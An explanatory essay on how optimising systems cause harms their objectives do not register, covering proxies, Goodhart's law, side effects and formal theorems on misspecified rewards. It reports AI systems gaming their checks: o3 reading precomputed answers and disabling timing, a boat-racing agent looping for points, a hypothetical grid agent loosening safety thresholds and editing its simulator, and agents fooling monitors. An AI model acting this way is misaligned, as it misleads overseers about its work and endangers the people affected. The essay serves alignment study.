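# Optimising systems that cause large harms without representing their actions as errors

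## What it means for an optimiser not to register a harm

An optimising system is a program or machine that scores each available option and takes the one with the best score. Route planners, advertising auctions, many trading programs and most machine-learning systems work this way. The score reflects what the builders chose to measure. If an option injures someone and the injury doesn't affect the score, the system ranks the option as if it were harmless and keeps taking it as long as it scores best. The system can repeat the same harm thousands of times without any part malfunctioning, while all its measurements indicate success.

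### A router that counts minutes

A delivery company might use software that picks the route with the fewest expected minutes for each van trip. Expected travel time is the software's *objective function*, the quantity that designers build or train a system to maximise or minimise. The company and the people on the street also care about injuries, so injuries are part of their *true utility*, meaning what they actually value, whether or not anyone has written it down.

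Suppose two routes lead to the same address. The main road takes 41 minutes and causes one injury per million trips. A short cut past a school takes 38 minutes and causes fifty. Then:

score = minutes

true cost = minutes + c × (chance of an injury)

where c is the number of minutes the company would give up to prevent one injury. The main road is the better choice as soon as c passes 3 ÷ 0.000049, which is about 61,000 minutes, or a little over a thousand hours of driving. Most people would pay that to spare a child. The software takes the short cut whatever the value of c, because c appears nowhere in the score.

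Injuries might affect the score through lost time, though a van that clips a cyclist and drives on loses none. If a collision holds a van up for an hour, the expected delay on the short cut is fifty in a million times sixty minutes, or about a fifth of a second, far less than the three minutes saved.

Minutes are a *proxy* here, a measurable quantity used as the objective function in place of the true utility. Any difference between the two is a *misspecification*. The router does have an *error signal*, a quantity inside the system that changes when something has gone wrong and alters what the system does next. For example, when roadworks make a trip run long, the recorded minutes rise and the router sends later vans another way. An injury, however, is an *unregistered harm*, one that changes no error signal in the system that causes it.

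The true utility has to include what the affected people value, not just what the designer wants. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) separates the "ideal specification" (what the designer wants) from the "design specification" (the proxy the designer writes down) and the "revealed specification" (what the system turns out to do). It adds that a well-specified system can still cause harm if its designer is malicious or indifferent. If a company cared nothing for pedestrians, its routing system could match its wishes perfectly without making pedestrians any safer. If the true utility were only the designer's, the definition would exclude the worst cases.

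*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives a standard description of the router's blind spot. Its running example is an office robot. If the robot is rewarded only for moving a box across the room, it will probably knock over a vase in its way, because an objective that covers one aspect of a large environment "implicitly expresses indifference" to the rest. Even a tiny gain on the task is then enough to justify a large disruption. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also break electrical sockets, walls and many other things, and nobody can list them all. Amodei and colleagues expected such *side effects* to be bad on average, since the room as it stands already reflects what people like.

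"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" distinguishes side effects from *reward hacking*, which is scoring well on the proxy while failing or damaging the intended task. A robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box still delivers the box. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can switch off its camera and leave the office dirty. Both robots score equally well.

### Proxies under pressure

Designers use proxies because the real goal is often too vague to write down or too expensive to measure, and a proxy that has tracked the goal for years looks safe. The classic warning against relying on that record comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks began to steer inflation by targeting whichever measure of the money supply had the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks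 had targeted. In a first-person account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls telling a conference in Sydney that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who want to use it for control. He meant this as a throwaway line, and he based it on limited observation rather than deeper analysis. Goodhart's law now refers to the general observation that a measure stops tracking its goal once someone makes it the target.

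On ordinary days, the amount of bleach an office-cleaning robot uses tracks the amount of cleaning it does. But if the robot is rewarded for using bleach, it can earn a high reward by pouring the bottle down the drain.

*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists the four forms of Goodhart's law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished, and the delivery company could meet all of them. The route with the lowest estimated time tends to be one whose time was underestimated (regressional). A link between speed and good driving that holds for ordinary routes can fail for extreme ones (extremal). Producing a sign of good work doesn't necessarily produce good work, as in the bleach example (causal). Drivers who know how they are measured can log parcels as delivered before the parcels reach the door (adversarial).

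This matters more under greater *optimisation pressure*, meaning how hard and how widely a system searches for options that score well. A human dispatcher who compares three familiar roads may never think of the street past the school, but software that compares every street in the city will find it on the first day.

Researchers disagree about how far this point extends. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that under strong optimisation, pushing the proxy further will plausibly reduce the designer's utility by default, and that nobody can tell in advance when this will begin. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a weaker claim. A positive correlation between proxy and target does not establish that the best option for one is the best for the other, but it does not follow that every proxy turns harmful or that more optimisation always makes things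 worse. The outcome depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment. The weaker claim seems right for the router, because in a town where the quickest roads were also the safest, minimising travel time would work well however hard the software searched.

### Where an error can leave a trace

An injury that is missing from the score may still show up somewhere else, and it matters a good deal where.

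The *training signal* is the feedback a learning system uses to adjust itself. For a game-playing agent it is the reward, and for a prediction system it comes from the *label*, the recorded outcome the system is trained to predict. A harm that appears in the training signal can change the system's behaviour directly, even when nobody is monitoring it.

A *runtime check* is a limit, alarm or comparison that operates while the system runs and sits outside its objective function. The delivery company could close a street to its vans after two collision reports, regardless of the effect on delivery times. Lacking even a very simple check can be disastrous. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson (2011) describes the loss of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. The captain could not see the doors from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light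 there to show their position, so he could only assume that someone had closed them. The ship capsized and 193 people died. For learning systems, Amodei and colleagues proposed "trip wires", loopholes that designers deliberately introduce and monitor, so that an agent that exploits one sets off an alarm and stops. They conceded that a capable enough agent might recognise the trap and avoid it. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) partly supports this concern. METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, found that real monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour by AI agents, but that the systems varied in quality and agents could disable or fool them.

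The last place a harm could register is in the system's own knowledge of what people wanted, which older systems lacked. For example, OpenAI researchers trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners with the game score as its reward, and nothing in the agent represented the idea of a race. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the boat circled a lagoon hitting the same three targets, repeatedly caught fire, and scored on average 20 percent above human players without finishing the race.

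Unlike many other optimisers, language models can be asked whether their actions match the user's intention. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), evaluators asked OpenAI's o3 to write fast code for a graphics processor. Its program looked up the answer that the scoring software had already computed and disabled the step that allowed accurate timing. When METR then asked o3 ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, it answered "no" every time.

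The model's answer to a later question shows that it can classify the plan correctly, but not that this classification played any part while the plan took shape. On some other tasks, o3 reliably judged its hacks to be what the user wanted. Still, in the ten-out-of-ten case, the information was available inside the system. It was not an error signal by the definition above, because it did not change what the system did next.

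### Three kinds of failure

People blame "the algorithm" for automated harms that have little in common, but a repair that works for one kind of failure can be useless for another.

In the simplest case, a system correctly pursues the wrong objective. The router is one example, and another is an American health-care algorithm that ranked patients by predicted cost when the hospitals wanted to find the sickest. Debugging will not help, since the code does what its programmers intended, and a stronger search may only find worse options. Someone has to change the objective or forbid certain ways of meeting it. Dharna and colleagues also distinguish a flawed reward, which needs a new reward, from a loophole in the environment, which needs a patch, though they admit that the boundary is fuzzy because the reward and the environment together define the task.

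A system with a sound objective but broken feedback looks similar from outside. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes a language model trained with a reward learned from human ratings of its text and a penalty that kept the output close to natural language. A change to the code flipped the sign of the reward. That would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the model kept writing fluent text while it was trained towards the lowest ratings. The raters had been told to mark sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the prompt. The raters registered the harm every time, but each low rating pushed the model further towards producing it. Rewording the objective would not have helped. The researchers needed correct code or, failing that, a runtime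 check. They suggest a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which would have let any rater halt the training.

Feedback can also fall short without a bug. Maier and colleagues use a standard decomposition of the gap between a trained system and the best possible one:

shortfall = optimisation error + estimation error + approximation error

Optimisation error arises because training stops before it finds the best available model, estimation error because the data are a limited sample of the world, and approximation error because no finite model can represent every function. None of these errors can be negative, so the system meets its stated objective exactly only if all three are zero, and in practice none is. If the sample is biased, the system corrects itself towards the wrong target, much as it would with a faulty sensor.

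The remaining kind, a *rule-executing system*, applies fixed rules and does not optimise. The software on NASA's Mars Polar Lander had a rule to shut down the descent engines when the landing legs signalled contact. The legs also produced spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent. These signals were expected, but the designers had not accounted for how the engine software would respond to them. It cut the engines early and the craft crashed. Such a system has no training to redo and no proxy to improve, so someone has to rewrite the rule or check the facts on which it acts.

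Leveson uses the lander to separate two properties that engineers often confuse. Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. The lander's legs and software were both reliable, but the lander was lost. Similarly, a chemical plant can make its product without interruption while releasing toxins into the neighbourhood. Since engineers define failure against requirements, a component that violates no requirement has not failed, even if it harms people nearby. The same applies to the router, an optimiser whose requirements cover only minutes. Leveson proposes stating constraints (do not poison bystanders) separately from the mission (make chemicals), because the constraints can seldom be inferred from the mission.

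### Speed, scale and delay

A careless van driver does limited damage before someone complains. For an automated system the total is roughly

harm before anyone intervenes ≈ harm per action × actions per second × delay in seconds

where the delay runs until an outside party notices. Any consistent unit of time will do. If the company's vans make 10,000 trips a day along short cuts like the one past the school, and the first warning is an insurer's report after 90 days, the expected toll is 0.00005 × 10,000 × 90, or 45 injuries. On the main roads it would have been about one. No single trip looks alarming at a risk of one in twenty thousand.

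In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) accepted that people can in principle criticise what a machine does. He worried that they might understand it only long after the criticism had stopped being useful, because people and machines operate on "two distinct time scales". He pictured a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. He also compared the supervisor of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has sound muscles but cannot stand because he gets no information about the position of his limbs. Being able to switch a machine off is not much use if the supervisor does not know when to do it. Wiener concluded that when machines act too fast for us to correct them, we had better be sure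 that the purpose we put in is "the purpose which we really desire".

The delay in the formula implicitly includes the time it takes to stop a system as well as the time it takes to notice the harm. In Wiener's retelling of the sorcerer's apprentice, the boy sees at once that the enchanted broom is flooding the house, but if he then had to search his master's books for the spell that stops it, he might drown before he found it.

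The three factors combine differently in different systems. Trading software combines a huge number of actions with a short delay. The flash crash of 2010 and the Knight Capital failure of 2012 each did their damage in under an hour. For the language model with the flipped sign, the delay was one night, because its developers were asleep while it trained and discovered the error only after the run had ended. Other systems act slowly and go unnoticed for much longer. Rudner and Toner think these should worry policymakers more, because they pass every test before release and their effects appear only over long periods or at large scale. They cite a résumé-screening tool at Amazon, which engineers had worked on for several months before they discovered that it marked down applications containing words such as "women's".

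The formula is only an approximation because it treats the harm per action as constant, and some systems change the conditions in which they act. Amodei and colleagues give the example of an advertising program that shows popular adverts in larger type, which makes them more popular still, until an advert that got a brief burst of clicks becomes permanently dominant. With this kind of feedback, the harm per action grows during the delay, so doubling the delay more than doubles the total harm.

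## Proofs about objectives that leave something out

Leaving safety out of the router's objective does no harm in a town where the quickest roads are also the safest. Several mathematical results show when an omission like this must eventually cause harm and when the outcome depends on luck.

Omissions from an objective are very hard to avoid. Economists and lawyers met the problem in contracts long before machine learning researchers did. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function to a contract with a human agent. A complete contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. People almost never write one, because they cannot foresee every circumstance, drafting takes time, and a court cannot enforce a term about something it cannot verify. Even a promise to deliver a hundred pounds of peas next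 Tuesday for $200 has gaps, because it doesn't mention rotten peas or a hurricane that destroys the crop. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are likewise "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models, which have too many possible outputs for anyone to assign each one the right reward.

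### A shared budget

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an optimiser whose objective omits some of what people care about. A state of the world, s, is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that people care about. True utility U rises strictly with every attribute. Resources are finite, so a state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the constraint function C also rises strictly with every attribute. Each attribute has a lower bound. The optimiser receives a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes, with J < L, and keeps changing the state, by any path, until the proxy reaches or approaches its highest feasible value.

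Their Theorem 1 is that if this process converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lower bound. Suppose a missing attribute were still above its bound. The optimiser could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the process could not yet have reached its optimum. The argument requires only that lowering a missing attribute frees resources the optimiser can use, not that the optimiser is hostile to anything.

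An example with two attributes, each with a lower bound of zero, shows the effect:

true utility = √s1 + √s2

proxy = √s1

constraint: s1 + s2 ≤ 10

The square roots make each extra unit of an attribute worth less than the one before. The world starts at (3, 3), with four units of the budget unused. The table shows one path the optimiser could take, along with the results if logarithms replace the square roots.

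| State (s1, s2) | Proxy, roots | True utility, roots | Proxy, logs | True utility, logs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (3, 3) | 1.73 | 3.46 | 1.10 | 2.20 |
| (7, 3) | 2.65 | 4.38 | 1.95 | 3.04 |
| (9, 1) | 3.00 | 4.00 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| (9.9, 0.1) | 3.15 | 3.46 | 2.29 | −0.01 |
| (10, 0) | 3.16 | 3.16 | 2.30 | no lower limit |

Up to (7, 3) the optimiser uses idle resources, and true utility rises with the proxy. After that, every unit added to s1 comes out of s2. The best feasible state is (5, 5), with a true utility of 4.47, but the proxy does not direct the optimiser there. With square-root utilities, true utility stays above its starting value until s1 reaches about 9.9, so anyone comparing the present with the starting point would see an improvement until the last tenth of a unit. Harm could also come first if the optimiser went straight from (3, 3) to (4, 0), which would raise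 the proxy from 1.73 to 2 but lower true utility from 3.46 to 2.

With logarithmic utility, the loss has no limit. Each time s2 shrinks by a factor of ten, true utility falls by about 2.3, yet the proxy can rise by only 0.01 in total from its value at (9.9, 0.1). Logarithms suit an attribute people cannot do without, such as drinking water, because no amount of anything else makes up for having none of it.

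Theorem 2 gives the general condition for this kind of loss. For every level of true utility, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and are worth at least that much must be *compact*. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction either exhausts the resources or makes things worse than that level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under this condition, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility down to any given level, provided that the lower bound of an omitted attribute is low enough. The converse also holds. A better search algorithm doesn't help, because the result covers every path that maximises the proxy.

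The proviso about lower bounds matters because the bound determines whether people end up better or worse off. Suppose that in the logarithmic example a law keeps s2 from falling below 2. The optimiser then stops at (8, 2), where true utility is 2.77, higher than at the start. If the law sets the minimum at 1, the optimiser stops at (9, 1) and people are exactly as well off as before. If the minimum is 0.1, they end up worse off.

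In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth bases one of his two objections to Theorem 2 on this point. He argues that compactness is too weak to explain actual harm, since a lower bound can protect people from the decline, and also too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a worst possible value. Proxies can do damage even when utility has a lower limit, as in the square-root example, where true utility can never fall below zero.

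Neth proposes a different condition, *Actual Balance*: some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and every feasible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than today. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that optimising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The square-root example meets the condition, since the highest feasible utility without s2 is 3.16 and people start with 3.46. Neth's condition seems more useful in practice because people can judge it without knowing the whole utility function. They only have to decide whether any feasible gain in the measured attribute would make up for losing the omitted one altogether. Faster deliveries, for example, clearly wouldn't make up for the complete loss of children's safety. Like Theorem 1, though, the result doesn't establish how soon the harm will come.

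### When an omitted attribute survives

Theorem 1 depends on the attributes competing for resources. Because C rises with every attribute, lowering one frees resources that the optimiser can use to raise others. This is realistic for a budget, a work shift or the space on a screen. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a content recommender whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but include only the first two in the proxy. The squares of the four quantities can sum to at most 100. An even split gives five of each, for a total of 20. Maximising the proxy gives about 7.07 each to the first two and nothing to the others, for a total of 14.1. The omitted quantities don't fall below zero, because under this formula negative values count towards the limit as much as positive ones.

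The theorem applies even when an omitted attribute competes only slightly for resources. The vase in the office robot's path uses none of the robot's resources, but going round it takes a second or two. If lowering an omitted attribute frees nothing at all, the optimiser gains nothing by lowering it and the theorem does not apply. The attribute may then survive, or it may disappear as a by-product of something else.

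Some attributes support each other instead. Suppose that in the square-root example s1 can never exceed four times s2, much as a delivery company cannot keep its vans on the road without rested drivers. The optimiser now stops at (8, 2), because any further cut to s2 would also lower s1. True utility ends at 4.24, well above the start. But the optimiser preserves only as much s2 as it needs to maintain s1, and people would still prefer (5, 5).

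Competition does not always lead to harm either. Neth describes a case in which true utility is x + 2y, the proxy is y and the budget is x + y ≤ 5. Maximising the proxy puts everything into y and leaves x at its minimum, which also maximises true utility. The same would be true of a company that stopped spending money on brochures nobody reads.

Theorem 1 also requires the proxy to keep rising with every attribute it includes, but many real targets level off. A parcel due by noon is on time whether it arrives at ten or at eleven. If the proxy in the square-root example stopped rising at s1 = 7, an optimiser at (7, 3) would have no reason to increase s1 further. It would have no reason to protect s2 either, since (7, 0) scores just as well. A target that levels off therefore removes the incentive to sacrifice omitted attributes but does not protect them, and the incentive returns if managers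 raise the target every quarter.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that designers may not solve the problem even by listing everything they care about. They study proxies that rise with every attribute people value but weigh the attributes against each other incorrectly. In the example above, the proxy 3s1 + s2 includes both attributes, but its maximum is still at (10, 0), where true utility is 3.16.

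Their theorem concerns the efficient frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. If the set of feasible states is bounded, optimising some proxy of this kind will reduce true utility to a given level or below if and only if some state on the frontier has utility that low. Cross and colleagues give the example of a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Its best-scoring plan could be to serve as many meals as possible and satisfy nobody. The theorem shows that such proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. How far optimising them can lower true utility depends on the shape of the feasible set. In the square-root example, optimising a proxy that rises with both attributes cannot bring true utility below 3.16.

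### Limiting change and revising the objective

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse is to hold every omitted attribute at its current value. If the proxy correctly measures how the other attributes contribute to utility with the omitted ones fixed, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. In the square-root example, s2 stays at 3 and the optimiser stops at (7, 3), which achieves 98 percent of the maximum possible utility.

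The difficulty is that the system would have to leave alone many things that nobody has listed. Researchers have tried to approximate this by penalising changes to the world as a whole, but a useful system has to change something, and sometimes it should break something. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a robot delivering boxes of medical equipment for trauma patients that cannot get them there in time without knocking over a vase.

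The other remedy is to let a person revise the proxy, or switch the system off, at regular intervals. This guarantees nothing by itself. Between two checks, an optimiser might destroy an enormous amount of some omitted attribute for a minute gain in the proxy, and the only sure protection is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* optimiser, which doesn't waste resources: it lowers an omitted attribute only when this helps the proxy. They then have the person build each new proxy from the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*:

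sensitivity of s_i = (∂U/∂s_i) ÷ (∂C/∂s_i)

The sensitivity of attribute i is the extra true utility from spending a little more of the budget on it. In the square-root example it equals 1/(2√s_i). At (7, 3) the sensitivity of s1 is 0.19 and that of s2 is 0.29, so the person changes the proxy to √s2. The optimiser then shifts resources back towards s2. At (5, 5) the two sensitivities are equal, and the person switches the optimiser off.

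If the person is slow to check, the optimiser passes (5, 5) and continues to (0, 10), where true utility is again only 3.16. The proof therefore assumes that the system does not change the world too quickly relative to the intervals between checks. This formalises Wiener's worry about two time scales. The proof also assumes that the system does not obstruct the revisions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that combining the two remedies leads to the best feasible state, but the proof relies on the assumptions of both.

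Neth objects that anyone who could calculate the sensitivities would have to be able to measure every attribute, and true utility as well. People use proxies because they can't do that. He suggests a less demanding rule, which is to monitor whether things are getting worse overall and stop if they are. In the example, this would halt the optimiser soon after (7, 3). The rule doesn't guarantee reaching the best state, or even improving on the start, but it requires much less information. For an unregistered harm, even that information may arrive late, like the insurer's report on the delivery vans.

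Another option from economics is to weaken the incentive. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on work by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) about jobs with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. Paying a teacher a fixed salary can be better than paying for test scores, because strong rewards for scores draw time away from teaching creative problem-solving. For the same reason, if designers cannot reliably reward a self-driving car for courtesy to other drivers, they might need to weaken its reward for speed.

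Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also explain why human contracts work fairly well despite their gaps. A person hired to carry boxes will walk around a vase that the contract never mentions, because law and custom supply an implied term about breakages. If she breaks the vase, she expects to pay for it, lose her reputation or at least feel ashamed. A robot given the same written terms has none of this. They conjecture that any robust solution will need to give AI systems access to norms outside the reward function, but they don't offer a method.

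### Objectives that disagree somewhere

The router doesn't fit the shared-budget model very well, since it picks from a list of routes and doesn't divide up resources. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a definition that covers it. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions in each situation, possibly at random, and J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π. A proxy and a true reward function are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that:

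J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then improves the score but makes the outcome worse. The main road and the short cut are such a pair.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If each clean room is worth 1, a proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it omits the kitchen. A proxy can also ignore differences in value and remain unhackable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy becomes hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, which are worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

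These omissions are safe only because the robot has few options. Suppose it can also act at random, and the proxy again omits the kitchen. Cleaning the attic with 90 percent probability earns 0.9 on both the proxy and the true objective. Cleaning the kitchen for certain earns 0 on the proxy but 1 on the true objective. The proxy now ranks the worse policy higher, so it is hackable.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy and a true reward function are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The result also holds if we consider only policies that come close to the best proxy score, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

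The reason is geometric. Let F(s, a) be how often a policy takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. Then:

J = sum over all s and a of R(s, a) × F(s, a)

Expected reward is therefore linear in these visit counts. If policies are plotted with one axis for each count, those with equal proxy reward lie on parallel flat surfaces, and so do those with equal true reward. If the two sets of surfaces are tilted relative to each other, then from any interior point some small step raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. When every small step leads to an available policy, this is avoided only if the two sets are parallel to each other.

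In a finite set of policies, a change that would raise the proxy reward but lower the true reward may lead to a policy outside the set. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for finite sets, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds to their theorem the missing condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. It also extends the impossibility result to systems that have the right objective but an inaccurate model of how the world responds. On large policy sets, a system with such a model will almost inevitably rank some pair of policies in the wrong order.

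These results are easy to overstate. A single misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, however small the difference and however unlikely the system is to find it. The definition even counts cases where the proxy would only lead the system to pass up a very good outcome it was unlikely to find anyway. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes, which is unlikely to come across a solution to climate change, and stress that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the standard "clearly too restrictive" and argues that a good definition should distinguish reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the goal. That criticism seems fair if the aim is to predict which systems will fail. The theorem still rules out a proxy that designers would like to have, one that is simpler than the true objective and safe whatever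 policy the system adopts.

### How a good measure stops working

The proofs so far derive the consequences of a fixed objective. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) starts instead from the statistical link between a measure and a goal, and divides Goodhart's law into four forms according to how that link fails.

The square-root example is a case of the extremal form, in which selection reaches a range where the old relationship fails. True utility and the proxy rise together until the spare resources run out at (7, 3), then move in opposite directions. Up to that point, the two are almost perfectly correlated. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments with trained agents in which true reward rose with the proxy at first and then collapsed.

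Manheim and Garrabrant consider the regressional form of Goodhart's law, in which the highest scores are partly noise. This is unavoidable for any inexact measure, but it is often mild. The goal is achieved less fully than the measure suggested, but the outcome does not necessarily get worse. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising a measure is useless, from a strong form, in which it damages the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of discrepancies between measure and goal. If extreme discrepancies are relatively common, selecting hard on the measure can pick them out and damage the goal.

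The outcome depends on how hard the system selects as well as on what its objective leaves out. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows that a system with sufficiently limited capabilities can improve on the status quo even with an imperfect proxy.

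## Proofs about how capability turns a misstated objective into catastrophe

The theorem about omitted attributes applies to any optimiser that keeps going until it reaches its best score, however capable it is. By contrast, in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy argue that an agent able to find the best-scoring option in a complex world will cause a catastrophe under virtually any fixed objective that people could practically specify, while a clumsy agent with the same objective would be harmless.

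### Ignorance with and without power

In this model, an *outcome* is a complete history of what the agent observes, such as every request, log and sensor reading on a computer network. The agent's policy determines how likely each outcome is, and the true reward gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designers give the agent a proxy reward. The agent learns exactly how its environment works, then follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

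Both rewards depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy call such objectives *consequentialist*, and the proofs cover only these. A *deontological* objective scores the actions themselves, as when developers train a system to imitate human experts. Consequentialist objectives are attractive because a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to do it. Leaving the method open is also risky, because the agent may find an extreme strategy that nobody thought to forbid.

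The definition of catastrophe uses two agents that know nothing about what people want. The first also knows nothing about the world. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will fall over and lie on the floor, which is useless but harmless. The *contemporary value* is the best expected true reward that a policy chosen without any of this knowledge can achieve. The second agent understands the world perfectly but maximises an arbitrary reward, such as the output of an untrained network connected to the robot's cameras. A superintelligent robot with this reward might rearrange everything within reach to produce a meaningless pattern of pixels. The *primordial value* is the best expected true reward from such an agent, and it should be close to zero. Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two values.

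*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) later replaced both reference points. It changed the upper one from the best achievable result to the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent, because an agent can fall short of the best and still do good. It changed the lower one from the worst achievable result to the value of a very simple random history unrelated to human preferences, because the worst result describes a malicious agent. People who cut down a rainforest do terrible harm to its animals, but arguably less than if they set out to torture them.

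### The information a safe proxy needs

The main theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* concerns how much information about the true reward the proxy must contain. The *attainability* of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows its environment could bring it about, averaged over all the environments that might turn out to be the real one. If the agent performs at or above the threshold, then:

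information in the proxy ≥ (1 ÷ best attainability) × KL(threshold ‖ baseline)

The best attainability is that of the most attainable outcome, and the baseline is the primordial value plus half a standard deviation. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For two weighted coins that land heads with probabilities p and q, it is:

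KL(p ‖ q) = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the baseline is 0.01, and the most attainable outcome has an attainability of one in a million. The KL term is then 2.33 bits, so the proxy must contain at least 2.3 million bits about the true reward.

A simplified case shows why the two factors multiply. Suppose 1 percent of outcomes are safe and every outcome has one of a million labels. Only outcomes with one particular label will be attainable, and the designers don't know which. The agent finds out, then picks the attainable outcome with the highest proxy reward. If the proxy contains no information, this outcome is safe 1 percent of the time. Raising the chance to 50 percent takes at least 2.33 bits for a single label, and the designers have to do this for all million labels because the proxy has to work in every environment the agent might meet.

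But 2.3 million bits is only about 290 kilobytes, roughly the plain text of a short novel. If the information comes from people choosing between pairs of outcomes, each choice supplies at most one bit, so the designers would need more than two million choices, which is a big project but not impossible. The theorem gives a minimum, so they might need more information than this, but a bound of this size does not show that safety is impractical to specify.

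The claim therefore depends on much more extreme values. Lowering the baseline from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the bound only to 5.6 million bits, because the bound depends on the baseline logarithmically. Attainability has a much larger effect, and a value of one in a trillion would raise the bound to about 290 gigabytes.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, because an outcome is a full history. Any particular history is very unlikely to be attainable, so a contingency plan might need to specify millions or billions of histories, and nobody can supply millions of terabytes. These figures are illustrative guesses.

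The terabyte figure is the weaker part of the argument. The KL term depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long it takes to write one out. If one history in a thousand were safe, about ten bits would pick out a safe one. A terabyte would be needed only if safe histories were as rare as a correct guess of eight trillion coin tosses. That could be true of random strings of sensor readings, nearly all of which are noise that no working machine would produce. But an agent can only bring about histories that are physically possible, and nobody knows what share of those is safe.

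### A grid with fewer outages

The paper illustrates the danger with an imaginary coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic simulations of performance and risk. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent reduces outages by loosening the thresholds, and it modifies the simulator so that the code keeps passing. Both measures look good while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. An agent that took random actions would probably never get a change accepted.

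The designers could forbid changes to the thresholds or run the tests on a simulator that the agent cannot edit. According to the paper, designers can usually patch a failure once they have identified it, but nobody can list every failure in advance, just as nobody can list everything an office robot might break.

One way to avoid catastrophe is to limit the agent's capability. Theorem 3, *Goldilocks' Law*, concerns an agent that starts by choosing at random among the best uninformed policies. The agent then multiplies each policy's probability by e raised to the power λ × (expected proxy reward), where λ is the optimisation pressure, and rescales the results to add up to one. However few bits the designers can supply, there is some proxy and some λ above zero for which the agent beats the contemporary value, provided that some of the policies are truly better than others.

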